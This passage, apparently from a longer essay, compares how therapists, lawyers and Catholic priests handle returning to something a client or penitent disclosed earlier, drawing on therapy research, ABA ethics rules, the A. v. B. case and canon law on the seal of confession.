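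Suppose instead that he arrived at session 5 with a crisis at work, they spent the hour on that, and the assault became a little harder to mention every week.

### Three therapists at session 12

A psychodynamic therapist assumes that people keep painful feelings out of their awareness, and that how they do this shows up in the session. Her main tool is interpretation, which means saying what she thinks may lie behind something the client says or does. The traditional advice, which goes back to Freud, is to wait until the client has almost reached an interpretation himself before offering it. If she offers it too early, he will probably reject it, or agree politely and feel nothing.

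So she would listen for a moment when he gets close to the subject of the assault, rather than open session 12 by telling him that it causes his panic. If he describes leaving a party because a man stood too near him, then makes a joke and asks about her holiday dates, she might say, "You moved off that quickly. I wondered if it came near what you told me on your way out a couple of months ago." She would also be curious about why he told her in the last two minutes of a session, and what it has been like for him not to talk about it since. The drawback is that such a moment may not come for months, and only she can judge whether it has.

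A cognitive-behavioural therapist can raise the assault more easily, because she and her client begin each session by agreeing on an agenda. She can propose it as an item: "It may have something to do with the panic, or nothing. Shall we put it on today's list, or another week's, or leave it off?" She doesn't wait for him to bring it up because she thinks that avoiding the subject herself may help keep his fear going. Avoiding reminders of the assault brings him immediate relief, so he keeps doing it and never finds out that he could bear them.

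If he turns out to have nightmares about the assault or to avoid places that remind him of it, she may suggest exposure therapy. She explains how it works and they agree when to start. He then recounts the memory aloud, in detail and many times, and gradually returns to safe places he has been avoiding. He knows beforehand which session will be the hard one. She asks much less of him with her question at session 12, since he can answer it without telling her anything more. But a compliant client may accept an agenda item because the therapist suggested it.

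A person-centred therapist follows Carl Rogers, who held that clients find their own direction if the therapist offers empathy, acceptance and honesty. She would normally wait for him to bring up the assault again. The assault took control away from him, and she doesn't want to do the same by choosing what he talks about. Rogers didn't try to hold on to details. *Counselor Recall of Specific Details* (Gardner, White and colleagues, 1988) quotes him as saying, "I really have a very non-specific memory of the whole interview."

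Her commitment to honesty does give her a way to bring up the assault. If she thinks about it every week, she can tell the client that it has been on her mind: "Something you told me a while ago has stayed with me. You don't need to talk about it, but I'd like you to know that I heard it."

All three therapists would accept it if the client declined to talk about it. They disagree mostly about what his silence means. The cognitive-behavioural therapist suspects avoidance, the person-centred therapist takes it as his decision, and the psychodynamic therapist would want to explore it before calling it avoidance or a decision. It would help to know why clients in general go quiet.

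### What clients keep back

Clients hide a good deal from their therapists. *Therapist Dishonesty and Its Association With Levels of Clinical Experience* (Jackson, Crumb and Farber, 2018) cites a survey in which 93% of clients reported lying to their therapist or being dishonest in some other way, a broad category. People also commonly withhold assault from clinicians of all kinds. In the two American panels described in *Assessment of Patient Nondisclosures to Clinicians of Experiencing Imminent Threats*, 29% and 42% of people who had been sexually assaulted had kept it from a clinician.

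Many of these clients say they would have liked the therapist to ask. In *Concealment of Suicidal Ideation in Psychotherapy*, Blanchard (2017) asked 612 clients who had been dishonest about something other than suicidal thoughts what would make them more honest. The most common answer, chosen by 47%, was "If my therapist asked me about it directly". Shame was the most common reason for hiding things, but 27% hadn't wanted to distract from other topics, and a therapist could address that concern by briefly telling clients they can raise other subjects.

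*Sex, Dishonesty, and Psychotherapy* (Love, 2019) reports what clients said made it hard to be honest about sex. When shown a list of possible answers, about 80% said they wanted the therapist to ask directly. Far fewer suggested this without the list (17 of the 55 people hiding details of their sex life and 14 of the 44 hiding desires or fantasies). One of them was in nearly the same position as the man in session 12. The subject had come up once, and he thought he could have said more if the therapist had "brought it up again after the first time it came up." Another client wanted the therapist to ask about smaller parts of the sexual relationship instead of asking for a description of the whole.

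Blanchard and Love worked in the same research group, so their results aren't independent. The clients were also predicting what would help, and nobody tested their predictions by asking them the question. A third of Blanchard's 612 clients said they would probably never be more honest about the topic with anyone. A question can also come at a bad time. Clients in research described in the British Psychological Society's *These are the therapist behaviours that are helpful or harmful* often found similar behaviour helpful in one session and a hindrance in another, apparently because of how or when the therapist did it.

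Even so, these answers make it hard to justify waiting indefinitely. Asking the man once, in a way that makes it easy to decline, would probably do him little harm. If he has been waiting to be asked, the therapist is wrong to stay silent, even if she means to be tactful, and he may have concluded that she forgot or couldn't bear to hear it.

### How therapists go back to earlier sessions

Researchers in Finland and Italy have studied recordings of therapists returning to things clients said weeks or months before. They use conversation analysis, which means transcribing talk in fine detail, including pauses, and working out how each remark responds to the one before. Bercelli, Rossano and Viaro (2013), in *Supra-session courses of action in psychotherapy*, found that therapists and clients develop a line of work over several sessions. The therapist first draws out the client's accounts of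 events and later offers an interpretation of them as a whole.

One of the three therapies in the 2018 chapter by Voutilainen and colleagues shows how long a therapist may wait before returning to a remark. The client, an Italian woman, was unhappy in her marriage. In session 4, while talking about her family, she accidentally said "my husband's wife". The therapist pointed out the slip, she corrected it, and he didn't pursue it. He also called her brother "good even three times over" and described the brother's wife as dominant.

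Three sessions later she called her own husband a good person. The therapist interrupted to ask how good, echoing his old phrase. She didn't follow at first, then said her husband was even more so than her brother. The therapist suggested that she was also even more dominant over her husband than her sister-in-law was over her brother. He then brought up the slip again, telling her "you once got them mixed up too." He checked that she remembered it and asked what she made of it. She said she had been the one directing things in her marriage. He used that answer to tell her again, more directly, how dominant she was towards her husband.

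The therapist brought up the slip openly, naming the earlier occasion and asking if the client remembered it. To bring up her brother, he repeated a striking phrase and relied on her to recognise it, which nearly failed. Voutilainen and colleagues note that odd or extreme expressions are easier to pick up again than plain talk. For an assault, the open method seems safer, because a client who isn't sure whether she has heard a hint may spend the rest of the session wondering.

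*Therapeutic change in interaction* (Voutilainen, Peräkylä and Ruusuvuori, 2011) examines a Finnish cognitive therapy in which the therapist returned to the same point for well over a year. The client, a woman in her early twenties, turned her anger at her mother into self-blame. The 57 hours of recordings contain 25 exchanges, in seven sessions, in which the therapist either drew out her implied criticism of her mother or questioned the self-blame.

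| When | Exchanges | How the client typically responded |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One session, six months into therapy | 6 | She resisted, sometimes after 12 seconds of silence |
| Five sessions over the following months | 13 | She agreed, then backed away |
| One session near the end | 6 | She agreed, and gave reasons of her own |

In one of the early exchanges, the therapist said it was no wonder the woman felt rejected. After a silence, the woman talked about defending her mother against her partner's criticism. She did not accept the therapist's conclusion but kept talking about the problem, which gave the therapist grounds to try again another day. The Norwegian GPs in Rønneberg and colleagues' focus groups, by contrast, rarely tried again after a refusal.

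In the remaining case in the 2018 chapter, a psychoanalysis, the client was the one who returned to an earlier subject. He had been complaining that his mother never encouraged his athletics. The analyst suggested that he had really missed his father, an alcoholic who left, and imagined the father serving on the athletics club's committee. The client didn't respond to the idea of the committee. Two sessions later he described, unprompted, his shame at his father's drinking in front of the local community. The researchers think the analyst's remark helped to open the subject, though neither man connected it to what the client said later.

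The three therapies were chosen because a theme developed clearly in each, so we can't use them to estimate how often returning to a subject puts a client off. The Finnish researchers and the therapist thought the cognitive therapy had gone very well, but nobody measured the outcome, and the woman might have changed her mind without the repetition. None of the three involved a client who had mentioned an assault once and then dropped it. The studies show that returning to a subject is an ordinary part of quite different kinds of therapy, and that a client's first refusal often isn't final.

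### Remembering it correctly

A therapist who brings up the assault needs to get the details right. Gardner and colleagues had 64 students listen to one of four versions of a six-minute recording, presented as part of a twelfth counselling session. In three places the counsellor recalled a detail, such as the name of the client's old roommate. Students who heard her get the details right gave her an average score of 191 on a standard rating form, compared with 159 from those who heard her get them wrong. Whether the details were relevant to the topic made almost no difference to the scores.

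That last result is surprising, and it probably doesn't carry over to an assault, since few people would mind much if a counsellor brought up the name of a dormitory for no reason. The students were also judging a stranger's therapy, and none of them heard a counsellor who recalled nothing, so the experiment compares correct memory with false memory and doesn't show whether keeping quiet is worse than either. For session 12, it supports only rereading the note from session 4 first and leaving out any detail that isn't in it.

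It is less clear whether a good memory also makes therapy work better. Callaway, Milner and colleagues (2026), in *Therapist memory for treatment contents*, followed 172 adults with depression and 19 therapists. The therapists periodically wrote down everything they could remember of the skills and insights they had covered with a patient. Among therapists trained in techniques for making sessions memorable, better memory of the whole treatment went with greater improvement in patients' depression up to six months afterwards, but not at twelve months. Among the other therapists, better memory went with better everyday functioning in patients a year later, but not with less depression. The study tested memory of what therapists had taught, not of what patients had confided. Therapists may also simply have remembered more about the patients who were doing well.

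### Stability before detail

Another reason many trauma therapists would hesitate at session 12 is that the man may not be ready. The phased approach to trauma, best known from the work of the American psychiatrist Judith Herman, puts safety and stability first. The client learns to calm himself when memories intrude, and deals with problems like poor sleep, heavy drinking or a dangerous home. He and the therapist go through the memory in detail only after that, and then turn to rebuilding his relationships and ordinary life. Therapists who follow this order worry that a client who can't yet manage strong feelings will be overwhelmed by the memory, and may drop out or get worse.

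A counsellor writing in 2026 for BACP, the British Association for Counselling and Psychotherapy, describes a small version of this within a single session. A severely depressed client arrived too tense to organise their thoughts. The counsellor slowed down, allowed silences and asked nothing about the past until the client could reflect. The counsellor now starts every session by steadying the client. The account is plausible, but it is one counsellor's reading of one client, and the delay lasted minutes, whereas in the phased approach it can last months.

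Critics of spending months on preparation argue that most people with post-traumatic stress can tolerate working on the memory sooner than therapists expect, and that delay prolongs their symptoms and may confirm their belief that the memory is too dangerous to touch. An American trial from 2010 gave phased treatment some support. Women abused as children did better when they learned to manage emotions before exposure than when they had supportive counselling before it. But every woman who got exposure had to wait for it, so the trial didn't test whether waiting was better than starting at once. Two Dutch trials reported in 2021 did make that comparison, and neither found that preparation gave better results. Supporters can still reply that trials tend to leave out people in acute danger, for whom the case for waiting is strongest.

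Either way, the dispute is about when to go into detail, and it gives the therapist no reason to act as if the man had never spoken. She can tell him, "I haven't forgotten what you said about the assault. I'd like us to get the panic under better control first, and then I'll ask whether you want to go into it." If she waits without telling him, he can't know that she has a plan or object to it.

### Asking again about suicidal thoughts

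If the man had said in session 4 that he sometimes thought about killing himself, all three kinds of therapist should ask about it in session 5 and keep asking, even the person-centred therapist, who would usually follow his lead. Suicidal thoughts can return or worsen within days, so his earlier answers soon go out of date, and he could die if the therapist fails to ask.

One "no" isn't very reliable either. Roughly half of people with suicidal thoughts deny them when a health professional or researcher asks, according to an analysis reported in Psychiatric News' *Half of Patients With Suicidal Thoughts Deny It* (2021). Blanchard cites a study of 355 clients at a college counselling centre in which about 14% denied suicidal thoughts on the intake form but then admitted them to a counsellor during a full assessment. In another survey he cites, 31% of 547 therapy clients had lied to their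 therapist about suicidal thoughts, and 10% about a past suicide attempt.

Blanchard asked 107 people why they were hiding suicidal thoughts from a therapist. Nearly three-quarters said they feared practical consequences, above all being hospitalized against their will. He also asked 64 of them what the therapist could do differently. Ten wanted direct questions. One wrote, "I would discuss it if she were to bring it up again," explaining that the therapist had asked in the first session and never since. Thirteen thought nothing would help, including one whose therapist had called 911 after an earlier disclosure.

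The most common wish was for assurance about what would happen next. Twenty of the 64 wanted the therapist to promise not to report them, and eight wanted her to explain beforehand what would lead to a report. She can't honestly make that promise, but she can give the explanation. Without such assurance, the client may just deny it again if she repeats the question in the same words. She could first tell him that many people have suicidal thoughts, that talking about them doesn't by itself lead to hospitalization, and what would make her act, provided all of this is true where she works. Then she can ask whether he has thought about killing himself this week and, if so, whether he has a plan and the means to carry it out.

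Some therapists ask every client at every session. As with the Sydney doctor's refreshed file, the routine means no client has to wonder what he did to prompt the question. A therapist who rattled it off from a form would lose that advantage.

### When the client is a couple

Suppose the man and his wife go to a couples therapist, who sees each of them alone once before the joint sessions begin. In his private session, he tells the therapist about the assault, which his wife doesn't know about. If the therapist raises it in a joint session, his wife will find out. The ethics code of the American Association for Marriage and Family Therapy forbids revealing one partner's confidences to the other without written permission.

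Silently using the husband's disclosure is awkward here too. If the therapist suggests that the couple take physical intimacy more slowly, his wife may ask why, and the therapist would have to dodge the question or mislead her. The problem is worse if the secret is an affair he is still having, because his wife would be working to rebuild trust with the help of someone who knows he is deceiving her. The therapist can't tell her, and if the therapist abruptly ends the therapy, the wife may guess.

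Some couples therapists try to prevent this with a "no secrets" policy. Before either partner speaks to the therapist alone, both agree in writing that she may raise in joint sessions anything they tell her privately. In practice, she would usually press the partner who confided in her to tell the other, help that partner prepare, and stop the joint work if the partner refused. Other therapists promise to keep private sessions confidential. A compromise is for the therapist to reserve the right to decide what to share. This lets her treat an old assault differently from a current affair, but leaves the partners less sure what they have agreed to. Lawyers who act for two clients at once face a similar problem.

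A strict policy is fair to both partners and keeps the therapist out of the deception, but she may never hear about the affair as a result. Only seven clients in Love's study named infidelity as the hardest thing to be honest about. Five of those seven suggested nothing a therapist could do to change that, although most of them had probably never had to worry about a spouse in the room.

A no-secrets policy can also be dangerous if one partner is violent. Therapists see partners separately partly to ask about violence, and a frightened woman won't answer truthfully if she has just signed a form that lets the therapist repeat what she says in front of her husband. The policy needs a written exception for safety, and the therapist has to explain it to each partner alone before asking about violence.

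## Lawyers: duties to speak, limits on use, and clients who share a lawyer

Lawyers have less freedom than doctors or therapists to decide whether to bring something up, because written rules sometimes require them to. In the United States, these rules mostly follow the Model Rules of Professional Conduct, which the American Bar Association (ABA) writes and each state adopts with its own changes. ACC's *Ethical Quandaries in Legal Practice* (2024), course materials for company lawyers, reprints the Model Rules with the ABA's comments. A lawyer who breaks a rule can face discipline. The comments give guidance but add no obligations, according to the introductory notes in American Inns of Court's *Excerpts from the ABA Model Rules of Professional Conduct for Lawyers*.

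Suppose a woman hires a lawyer to negotiate a café lease. At their first meeting, she says she once fell four months behind on the rent for another café while she was depressed. She also mentions that she and her husband have separated and that her will still leaves him everything.

### What the client needs to know to decide

Rule 1.4 requires a lawyer to keep the client reasonably informed and to explain things well enough for the client to make informed decisions about the work. The rule doesn't mention past disclosures, but it can apply to them when a decision depends on one. If the landlord's draft lease has the woman promise that she has never been behind on commercial rent, she needs to know that the promise would be false before she decides whether to sign. She may have missed the clause, so the lawyer has to bring up the arrears. The lawyer doesn't have to mention the depression,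 because the reason she fell behind doesn't affect whether the promise is true.

The commission that drafted the Model Rules wanted this duty to be compulsory. Washington State Bar News' *RPC 1.4* (2024) reports that one reason was how often clients complained that their lawyers hadn't kept them informed. Clients can tell when their lawyer has stopped calling, but they are probably less likely to notice if a lawyer who calls every week never connects the lease with something they said in the first meeting.

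A comment to Rule 1.4 lets a lawyer delay passing on information if the client would be likely to react imprudently. Its example is a psychiatric diagnosis that the psychiatrist says would harm the client to hear. But lawyers may not withhold information for their own convenience or anyone else's. Some of the Norwegian GPs in Gullbrå and colleagues' focus groups avoided asking patients about their children because they were short of time, but a lawyer could not withhold information for that reason.

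The will is different, because the woman hired the lawyer for a lease. Rule 2.1 requires candid advice, but under its comments lawyers generally don't have to offer advice that nobody has asked for. They may have to if they know the client is planning something likely to have seriously bad legal consequences, but only if the plan is related to their work for the client. They have no duty to look for problems in the client's affairs or to give advice the client has said is unwanted, though they may volunteer advice that seems to be in the client's interest.

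So the lawyer must raise the arrears and may raise the will. A GP is responsible for the patient's health in general, so it would be odd for a GP to ignore a lump because the patient had come about a cough. The narrower duty makes some sense for lawyers, since clients often pay by the hour and may not want advice on the rest of their lives. But the will could easily matter more to this woman than the lease. The lawyer could mention it in one sentence ("You said your will still leaves everything to your husband, so you may want to get that looked at"), and she can ignore it. Unless she has asked the lawyer to leave the subject alone, it's hard to see a good reason not to mention it.

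### After the lease is signed

Under a comment to Rule 1.3, a lawyer hired for one matter stops representing the client once that matter is resolved. A client who has used the same lawyer for many matters over the years may assume that the lawyer is still looking after her. The comment advises lawyers to clear up any doubt about whether they still represent a client, preferably in writing. Otherwise, she may take silence from a lawyer who has closed her file to mean that nothing is wrong.

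In January 2026 the ABA's ethics committee issued Formal Opinion 520 on former clients' requests for information. According to the law firm Stinson, the opinion holds that the Rule 1.4 duty to answer clients' requests ends with the representation. A smaller duty remains under Rule 1.16(d), which protects clients when a lawyer's work for them ends. The Law for Lawyers Today's *What lawyers owe former clients after representation ends* (2026) lists four conditions for this duty: the lawyer learned the information while representing the client, the client can't get it elsewhere, it is important to the client's interests in the same matter, and answering is reasonably practicable.

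The duty can cover things the client said that nobody wrote down. This is one of the few professional rules that may require a confidant to repeat someone's disclosure back to them on request. But a lawyer who has forgotten what the client said doesn't have to try to refresh her memory. The opinion deals with answering requests, so it doesn't require her to call a former client about something she remembers.

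The committee interprets "the same matter" narrowly. In one of its illustrations, described in ABA Journal's *Lawyers must provide information to former clients, but there are limits*, a client has sold a business, and the old lawyer has to answer when the new one asks why the contract leaves out certain terms. In another, the new lawyer asks why the old one took certain actions in negotiating a contract, because the client may sue over them. The old lawyer doesn't have to answer, since the committee counts a malpractice claim as a different matter. This favors lawyers, and it means that former clients may be least able to get an explanation when they suspect their lawyer made a mistake.

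### Using information to the client's disadvantage

Rule 1.8(b) forbids lawyers from using information about a client's case to the client's disadvantage, unless the client gives informed consent or another rule makes an exception. In the American Bar Association's example, a lawyer who learns that a client plans to buy and develop several parcels of land may not buy one in competition with the client or recommend that another client buy one. However, a lawyer who learns, while working for one client, how a government agency interprets a trade law may use that knowledge to help other clients.

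The lawyer in the land example could break the rule without telling anyone anything, so the rule covers using information without disclosing it, which contextual integrity doesn't. The rule is fairly workable because it doesn't require lawyers to forget what they know, or to ask permission each time that knowledge influences their work. Canon 984 sets a similar rule for what Catholic priests hear in confession.

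But it only protects clients from disadvantage, and people can object to uses that don't disadvantage them. If the lawyer negotiates an easy way out of the lease because she thinks the woman might become depressed again, the woman may be better off and still be offended. The lawyer also decides whether a use is harmless, and the client may never find out about it. Rule 1.4 helps a little, since it requires the lawyer to consult the client about how to achieve the client's aims. If the easy exit means a higher rent, the lawyer has to explain the choice before arranging it, and the woman can say she'd rather have the lower rent.

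### When time makes information obsolete

Rule 1.9(c) extends this protection to former clients. Lawyers may not use a former client's information to that client's disadvantage unless it has become generally known, and they may reveal it only where the rules would let them reveal a current client's information. Bloomberg Law's *Lawyers’ Duty of Confidentiality, Part V* describes the ban on revealing it as permanent.

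Rule 1.9 also stops a lawyer from opposing a former client in a "substantially related" matter without the former client's written consent. Matters count as related if they involve the same dispute, or if there is a substantial risk that what the lawyer would normally have learned in the first would help the new client in the second. For example, a lawyer who has learned a great deal about a businessperson's private finances can't then represent that person's spouse in a divorce, according to a comment in the Nebraska Judicial Branch's *§ 3-501.9. Duties to former clients*, that state's version of the rule. The former client can object without revealing the secret, because whoever decides can infer what the lawyer knows from the kind of work the lawyer did.

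Under the same comment, information can become obsolete over time, which may affect whether two matters are related. Suppose a supplier asks the lawyer to sue the café owner over unpaid bills. If the lawyer went through the café owner's accounts last year, they would probably help the supplier, and the lawyer should refuse. If that was twelve years ago, the accounts may be useless and the lawyer may be free to take the case. But the lawyer still can't tell the supplier about the depression, because information stays confidential even when it is too old to be useful.

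The ABA's comment is about conflicts of interest, not what lawyers should mention to their own clients, but it suggests a useful question for them to ask, which is whether the information could still affect the work at hand. The answer depends on more than the information's age. If the woman comes back for a second café, the lawyer should ask for new accounts and ignore the old ones. The old arrears would still matter if the new lease required her to say whether she had *ever* been behind on rent.

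### The client whose story has changed

Suppose a man is suing a driver who hit his car. At their first meeting, he told his lawyer he was looking at his phone when the other car pulled out. Eight months later, as they prepare for trial, he says he will testify that his phone was in his bag.

Rule 3.3 forbids the lawyer to offer evidence she knows is false. Rule 1.4 requires her to consult her client when she knows he expects help that the rules forbid, so she can't just leave him off the witness list and say nothing. According to the comments to Rule 3.3, she should first try to persuade him not to give the false evidence. She should therefore speak to him privately about what he said at the first meeting before she does anything else about it.

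She also doesn't know that the new story is false. He may have been confused at the first meeting, or he may have meant that he checked his phone a minute earlier at a red light. Under the comments, lawyers should resolve doubts in the client's favour, but they can't ignore an obvious falsehood. So it makes sense to begin by asking, "When we first met, you told me you were looking at your phone. Now you're saying it was in your bag. Can you help me understand that?" If she opens with a warning about perjury, he may defend the new story just because she has attacked it.

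If he admits that the phone was in his hand but still wants to say it was in his bag, she must refuse to offer that part of his testimony, though she may call him to testify about the rest. A lawyer may refuse to offer evidence she only suspects is false, but she must let a criminal defendant testify unless she knows that the testimony will be false. Some places give criminal defendants more leeway. Under the D.C. Bar's version, a lawyer who can neither talk the client out of lying nor withdraw without seriously harming the client may let the client tell the story without questions that draw out the lie. She may not rely on the story in her closing argument.

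If the man surprises her by lying in court, she again has to talk to him first. The Colorado Bar Association's *Formal Ethics Opinion 123* (2011) tells lawyers to urge the client confidentially to correct the false testimony, and to take further steps only if the client refuses. Withdrawing the false evidence with the court's consent is usually enough. If it isn't, Rule 3.3 requires the lawyer to tell the court, even though doing so reveals a confidence.

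She has some choice about when to do this. In the North Carolina version of the comments, published by Justia, the lawyer doesn't have to act immediately, but must act before anyone is harmed by relying on the false testimony. The duty lasts until the case is over, including any appeal. The State Bar of Arizona's *ER 3.3 Candor Toward the Tribunal* applies it even to a lawyer who learns only after withdrawing that the client deceived the court. If the client has a new lawyer by then, the former lawyer has to go through the new one.

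The man may well feel that his honesty at the first meeting has been used against him. If he had lied from the start, his lawyer would probably have put him on the stand without objection. This is a serious problem because the ABA justifies confidentiality partly by arguing that people are more likely to seek legal advice, and therefore obey the law, when they know that what they say will stay private. Clients who hear about cases like this one may tell their lawyers less. The private conversation helps, since he can still change his mind before anyone else finds out. It may also save him from a bad cross-examination if the other side has his phone records.

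### A. v. B.

The lawyer in that case has one client. The decision is harder when a lawyer has two clients and one knows something the other doesn't. The best-known ruling on this is *A. v. B. v. Hill Wallack* (*A. v. B.*), from the Supreme Court of New Jersey. Pollock (1999), the judge who wrote the opinion, found no earlier court decision that settled the question.

In October 1997, a husband and wife hired Hill Wallack, a firm of about sixty lawyers, to plan their estates. A clerk misspelled their surname when opening the file. In January 1998, a woman hired the same firm to bring a paternity claim against the husband. The firm searched its records for a conflict of interest using the correct spelling of his name, so it missed the couple's file. One department then worked on her claim while another prepared his will.

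When Hill Wallack wrote to the husband about the paternity claim, he could have told the firm that he was also its client. He didn't, and he hired another firm to defend him. He denied being the father until a DNA test showed that he was. After the child's mother had sued, he and his wife signed their wills at Hill Wallack's office.

Each spouse's will left most of the estate to the other, or to the signer's own descendants if the other had already died. If the wife died first, her property would go to her husband and might later pass to a child she had never heard of, because New Jersey law counts children born outside a marriage as descendants.

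Hill Wallack discovered the problem when it asked the husband's new lawyers for details of his assets and they replied that the firm already had them. It stopped representing the mother. It then wrote to the husband that it believed it had to tell his wife about the child's existence, but not the child's identity. The letter said he should tell her himself or the firm would. He went to court to stop the firm from telling her.

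The court ruled unanimously that the firm could tell her. Two of the firm's duties were in conflict, because it had to keep the husband's information confidential and also had to tell the wife what she needed to know to make decisions about her will. The main steps in Pollock's reasoning were:

- New Jersey requires lawyers to reveal a confidence to prevent certain serious harms, but the chance that the child would inherit from the wife was too remote to count as one of them.
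- New Jersey also *allows* lawyers to reveal a confidence to put right a client's fraud if the client used their services to commit it. The court read "fraud" broadly. Spouses planning their estates together can expect each other to disclose any children who might inherit, so hiding the child was a fraud on the wife. Child support could also use up money that she expected to inherit.
- The husband hadn't told the firm about the child in confidence. He had hidden it from the firm as well, so he had less reason to expect the firm to keep it secret.
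- Both spouses had signed letters acknowledging that information from one could become available to the other. The letters didn't expressly permit the firm to pass on confidences, but the court thought that their spirit supported it.

Because the firm wanted to tell the wife, the court didn't decide whether the firm was required to. The firm sensibly raised the matter with the husband first and gave him a chance to tell his wife himself, much as a lawyer with a lying witness starts with a private conversation. It also left out who the child was, which protected the mother, who had confided in the firm too.

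It is unclear how far the ruling applies outside New Jersey. When the court decided the case, the Model Rules had no exception for fraud. They have one now, but it requires a "substantial injury" to someone's finances or property, and the court thought the wife's possible loss was too remote to meet that requirement in New Jersey's own rules. A lawyer in a state that follows the Model Rules closely might therefore need another reason to tell someone in the wife's position.

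### What other authorities would do

Pollock also reviewed what lawyers' organisations had advised. The Restatement, an influential summary of American law by legal scholars and practitioners, let the lawyer decide whether to tell the other client when the clients had no agreement. The table gives its two examples about wills and opinions from two state ethics committees that forbade the lawyer from telling.

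| Source | What one client hides from the other | What the lawyer may do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Restatement, first example | A husband wants a trust for a secret child, using money he had meant for charity | Help him and say nothing, since the wife loses nothing |
| Restatement, second example | The trust would take a large share of what the wife expects to inherit | Withdraw if he won't tell her or allow the lawyer to; then choose whether to tell her |
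| Florida, Opinion 95-4 | A husband has secretly changed his will to benefit a woman he is having an affair with | Not tell the wife |
| New York, Opinion 555 | A business partner says "in confidence" that he is breaking the partnership agreement | Not tell the other partner |

The Restatement's examples differ only in what the secret would cost the wife. The husband is equally deceitful in both, and she would probably be just as hurt to find out. It isn't the job of a lawyer drafting wills to correct the deceit for its own sake, but the lawyer is responsible for whether the wills do what both clients think they do. The same limit separates the café lease from the café owner's will.

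Pollock also cites the American College of Trust and Estate Counsel, a national association of estate lawyers, which recommends that the lawyer first try to persuade the client to tell the other client. The lawyer should also warn that silence could have legal consequences, such as invalidating the wills. If that fails, the lawyer should weigh what the clients agreed, what they reasonably expected, and the harm that telling or not telling might do.

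An old opinion from NYCLA, the New York County lawyers' association, offers a compromise. Two clients shared the same lawyers, and one didn't know that the other had a child outside marriage and lawsuits over the child. The committee advised the lawyers to tell the client who didn't know only what was already on public record, and then stop acting for her. This worked because there were public records, whereas the change of will in the Florida example was not public.

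### Agreeing in advance

Clients can avoid much of this trouble by agreeing at the start what the lawyer will share. Under the comments to Rule 1.7, on conflicts of interest, lawyers should tell joint clients that they will share with each what the other says about the work, and that they will have to withdraw if one client asks them to keep something material from the other. Where the clients' interests may conflict, each must give informed consent, which the lawyer must confirm in writing. Lawyers usually do this in an engagement letter, which sets out the terms on which they will act.

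The letter should also warn the clients that privilege generally doesn't protect joint clients from each other. Privilege is the rule that normally stops a court from forcing a lawyer to reveal what a client said. If the couple divorce and fight over the estate plan in court, either may be able to use what the other told the lawyer as evidence.

In its letters, Hill Wallack warned only that information could become available to the other spouse, so the husband had room to argue. A clearer letter might read, "If I learn anything from either of you, or from anyone else, that could affect these wills, I will tell you both. If there is something you don't want your spouse to know, please see a different lawyer before you tell me." The phrase "or from anyone else" matters because Hill Wallack learned about the child from another client. The lawyer should also state in the letter when the arrangement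 ends. In the Florida example, the husband told the lawyer about his new will several months after the couple had signed theirs, and the spouses might have had different ideas about whether the lawyer still worked for them both.

Clients can also agree to keep some things private from each other. The comments describe two businesses that share a lawyer for a joint venture and agree that the lawyer won't pass one's trade secrets to the other, if withholding them won't harm the work. A couple could make a similar exception for details such as medical history that has no effect on the wills. Under the Restatement, lawyers must honour agreements of both kinds.

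A sharing agreement resembles the no-secrets policies of some couples therapists and has the same weakness, since someone with a secret may not mention it. The husband in *A. v. B.* hid his child despite the letters. Still, a clear letter warns each spouse before they confide anything, and an honest spouse with a secret can then hire a separate lawyer.

### Does secrecy leave the other spouse exposed?

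The Florida example shows the case against strict secrecy. The couple's lawyer knows that the wife's plans rest on a false belief about her husband's will but is not allowed to correct it, even though she is also a client and is relying on the lawyer to make sure the plan works. The law professor Teresa Collett, whom Pollock quotes, called it "fundamentally unfair" for the husband to enjoy the advantages of joint planning while denying them to his wife. Collett thought lawyers should be required to tell.

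Defenders of secrecy can reply that clients will confide less in a lawyer who might repeat what they say. A husband who expects the lawyer to tell his wife everything won't mention the affair, and then the lawyer can't urge him to tell her or warn him what could happen if he doesn't. The Florida committee also argued that spouses don't necessarily expect a shared lawyer to pass on everything. And the wife may get some protection even if the lawyer keeps the secret. The Restatement allows the lawyer to withdraw and tell her only that her husband won't permit the lawyer to disclose something, which gives her good reason to hire her own lawyer and review her will.

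This reply is reasonable when the wife would lose little or nothing because of the secret. It is much weaker when she stands to lose a large part of her inheritance, because the benefit to her depends on the lawyer persuading her husband, and in the hard cases he has already refused. Nobody in this debate offers figures on how often such persuasion works, or how many clients would stop confiding if lawyers could disclose these secrets. A notice of withdrawal that gives no reason also protects the secret poorly, since it may lead her to imagine something worse than the truth. The reply has little force if the couple signed a clear agreement to share information, because the husband knew before he spoke that the lawyer would tell her.

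## Clergy: the rule against mentioning a confession, even to the penitent

Lawyers sometimes have to remind a client of something the client told them, but a Catholic priest usually may not remind someone of what they confessed. In confession, Catholics tell a priest their sins, and if they are sorry and mean to change, he gives them absolution, which they believe brings God's forgiveness. The priest must keep what he heard secret, even when he is talking to the penitent, the person who confessed. Catholics call this duty the seal.

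Suppose a man confesses on Saturday that he has taken £900 from the till at the garden centre where he works. The priest tells him to pay it back and absolves him. On Monday the man comes to the parish office to arrange his daughter's baptism, and the same priest is there. Before the confession, the priest had been planning to ask him to help count the Sunday collection. He also wants to know whether the man has returned the money.

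### What the priest may not say

The Vatican's *Code of Canon Law* forbids a priest to betray a penitent "in words or in any manner and for any reason" (canon 983). It also forbids him to use what he learned in confession to the penitent's detriment, even when there is no risk of revealing the confession (canon 984).

Neither canon mentions talking to the penitent. In a 1994 address, translated by the Catholic blog Paths of Love, Pope John Paul II said that the seal forbids a priest even to hint at a confession when talking to the penitent outside the sacrament, unless the penitent has explicitly agreed. The Apostolic Penitentiary, the Vatican office responsible for matters of conscience, repeated this in a 2019 Note.

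So the priest can't ask, "Did you sort out that business with the money?" He can ask how work is going if he would have asked anyway, but he can't hint at the confession with a look. According to the Catholic Encyclopedia's *The Law of the Seal of Confession*, a council at Durham in 1220 forbade priests to make hints such as "I know what manner of men ye are." John Paul also told priests not to bring up innocent facts from a confession if the reminder might displease the penitent. If the man said on Saturday that he was behind on his mortgage, the priest shouldn't mention the mortgage on Monday either.

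The Hermeneutic of Continuity's *The seal of confession* (2011), a priest's account that draws on a standard Jesuit manual, applies the rule even when the penitent returns to confession. But it says that someone who confesses regularly and keeps struggling with the same temptation can give the priest standing permission to refer back to it. If a penitent only seems to assume that the priest will remember, the priest should ask explicitly for permission.

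### Using a confession without mentioning it

Canon 984 seems to bar the priest from quietly asking somebody else to count the collection. Even if the man never found out, he would lose a position of trust because of what he confessed. The canon's second part also forbids anyone in authority to use knowledge of sins from confession in "external governance", which means running the Church's affairs. Counting the collection is a small job, and a canon lawyer might dispute whether losing it counts as a detriment. The safer course is for the priest to do whatever he would have done on Friday. The parish then bears the risk, which is small if two people always count together.

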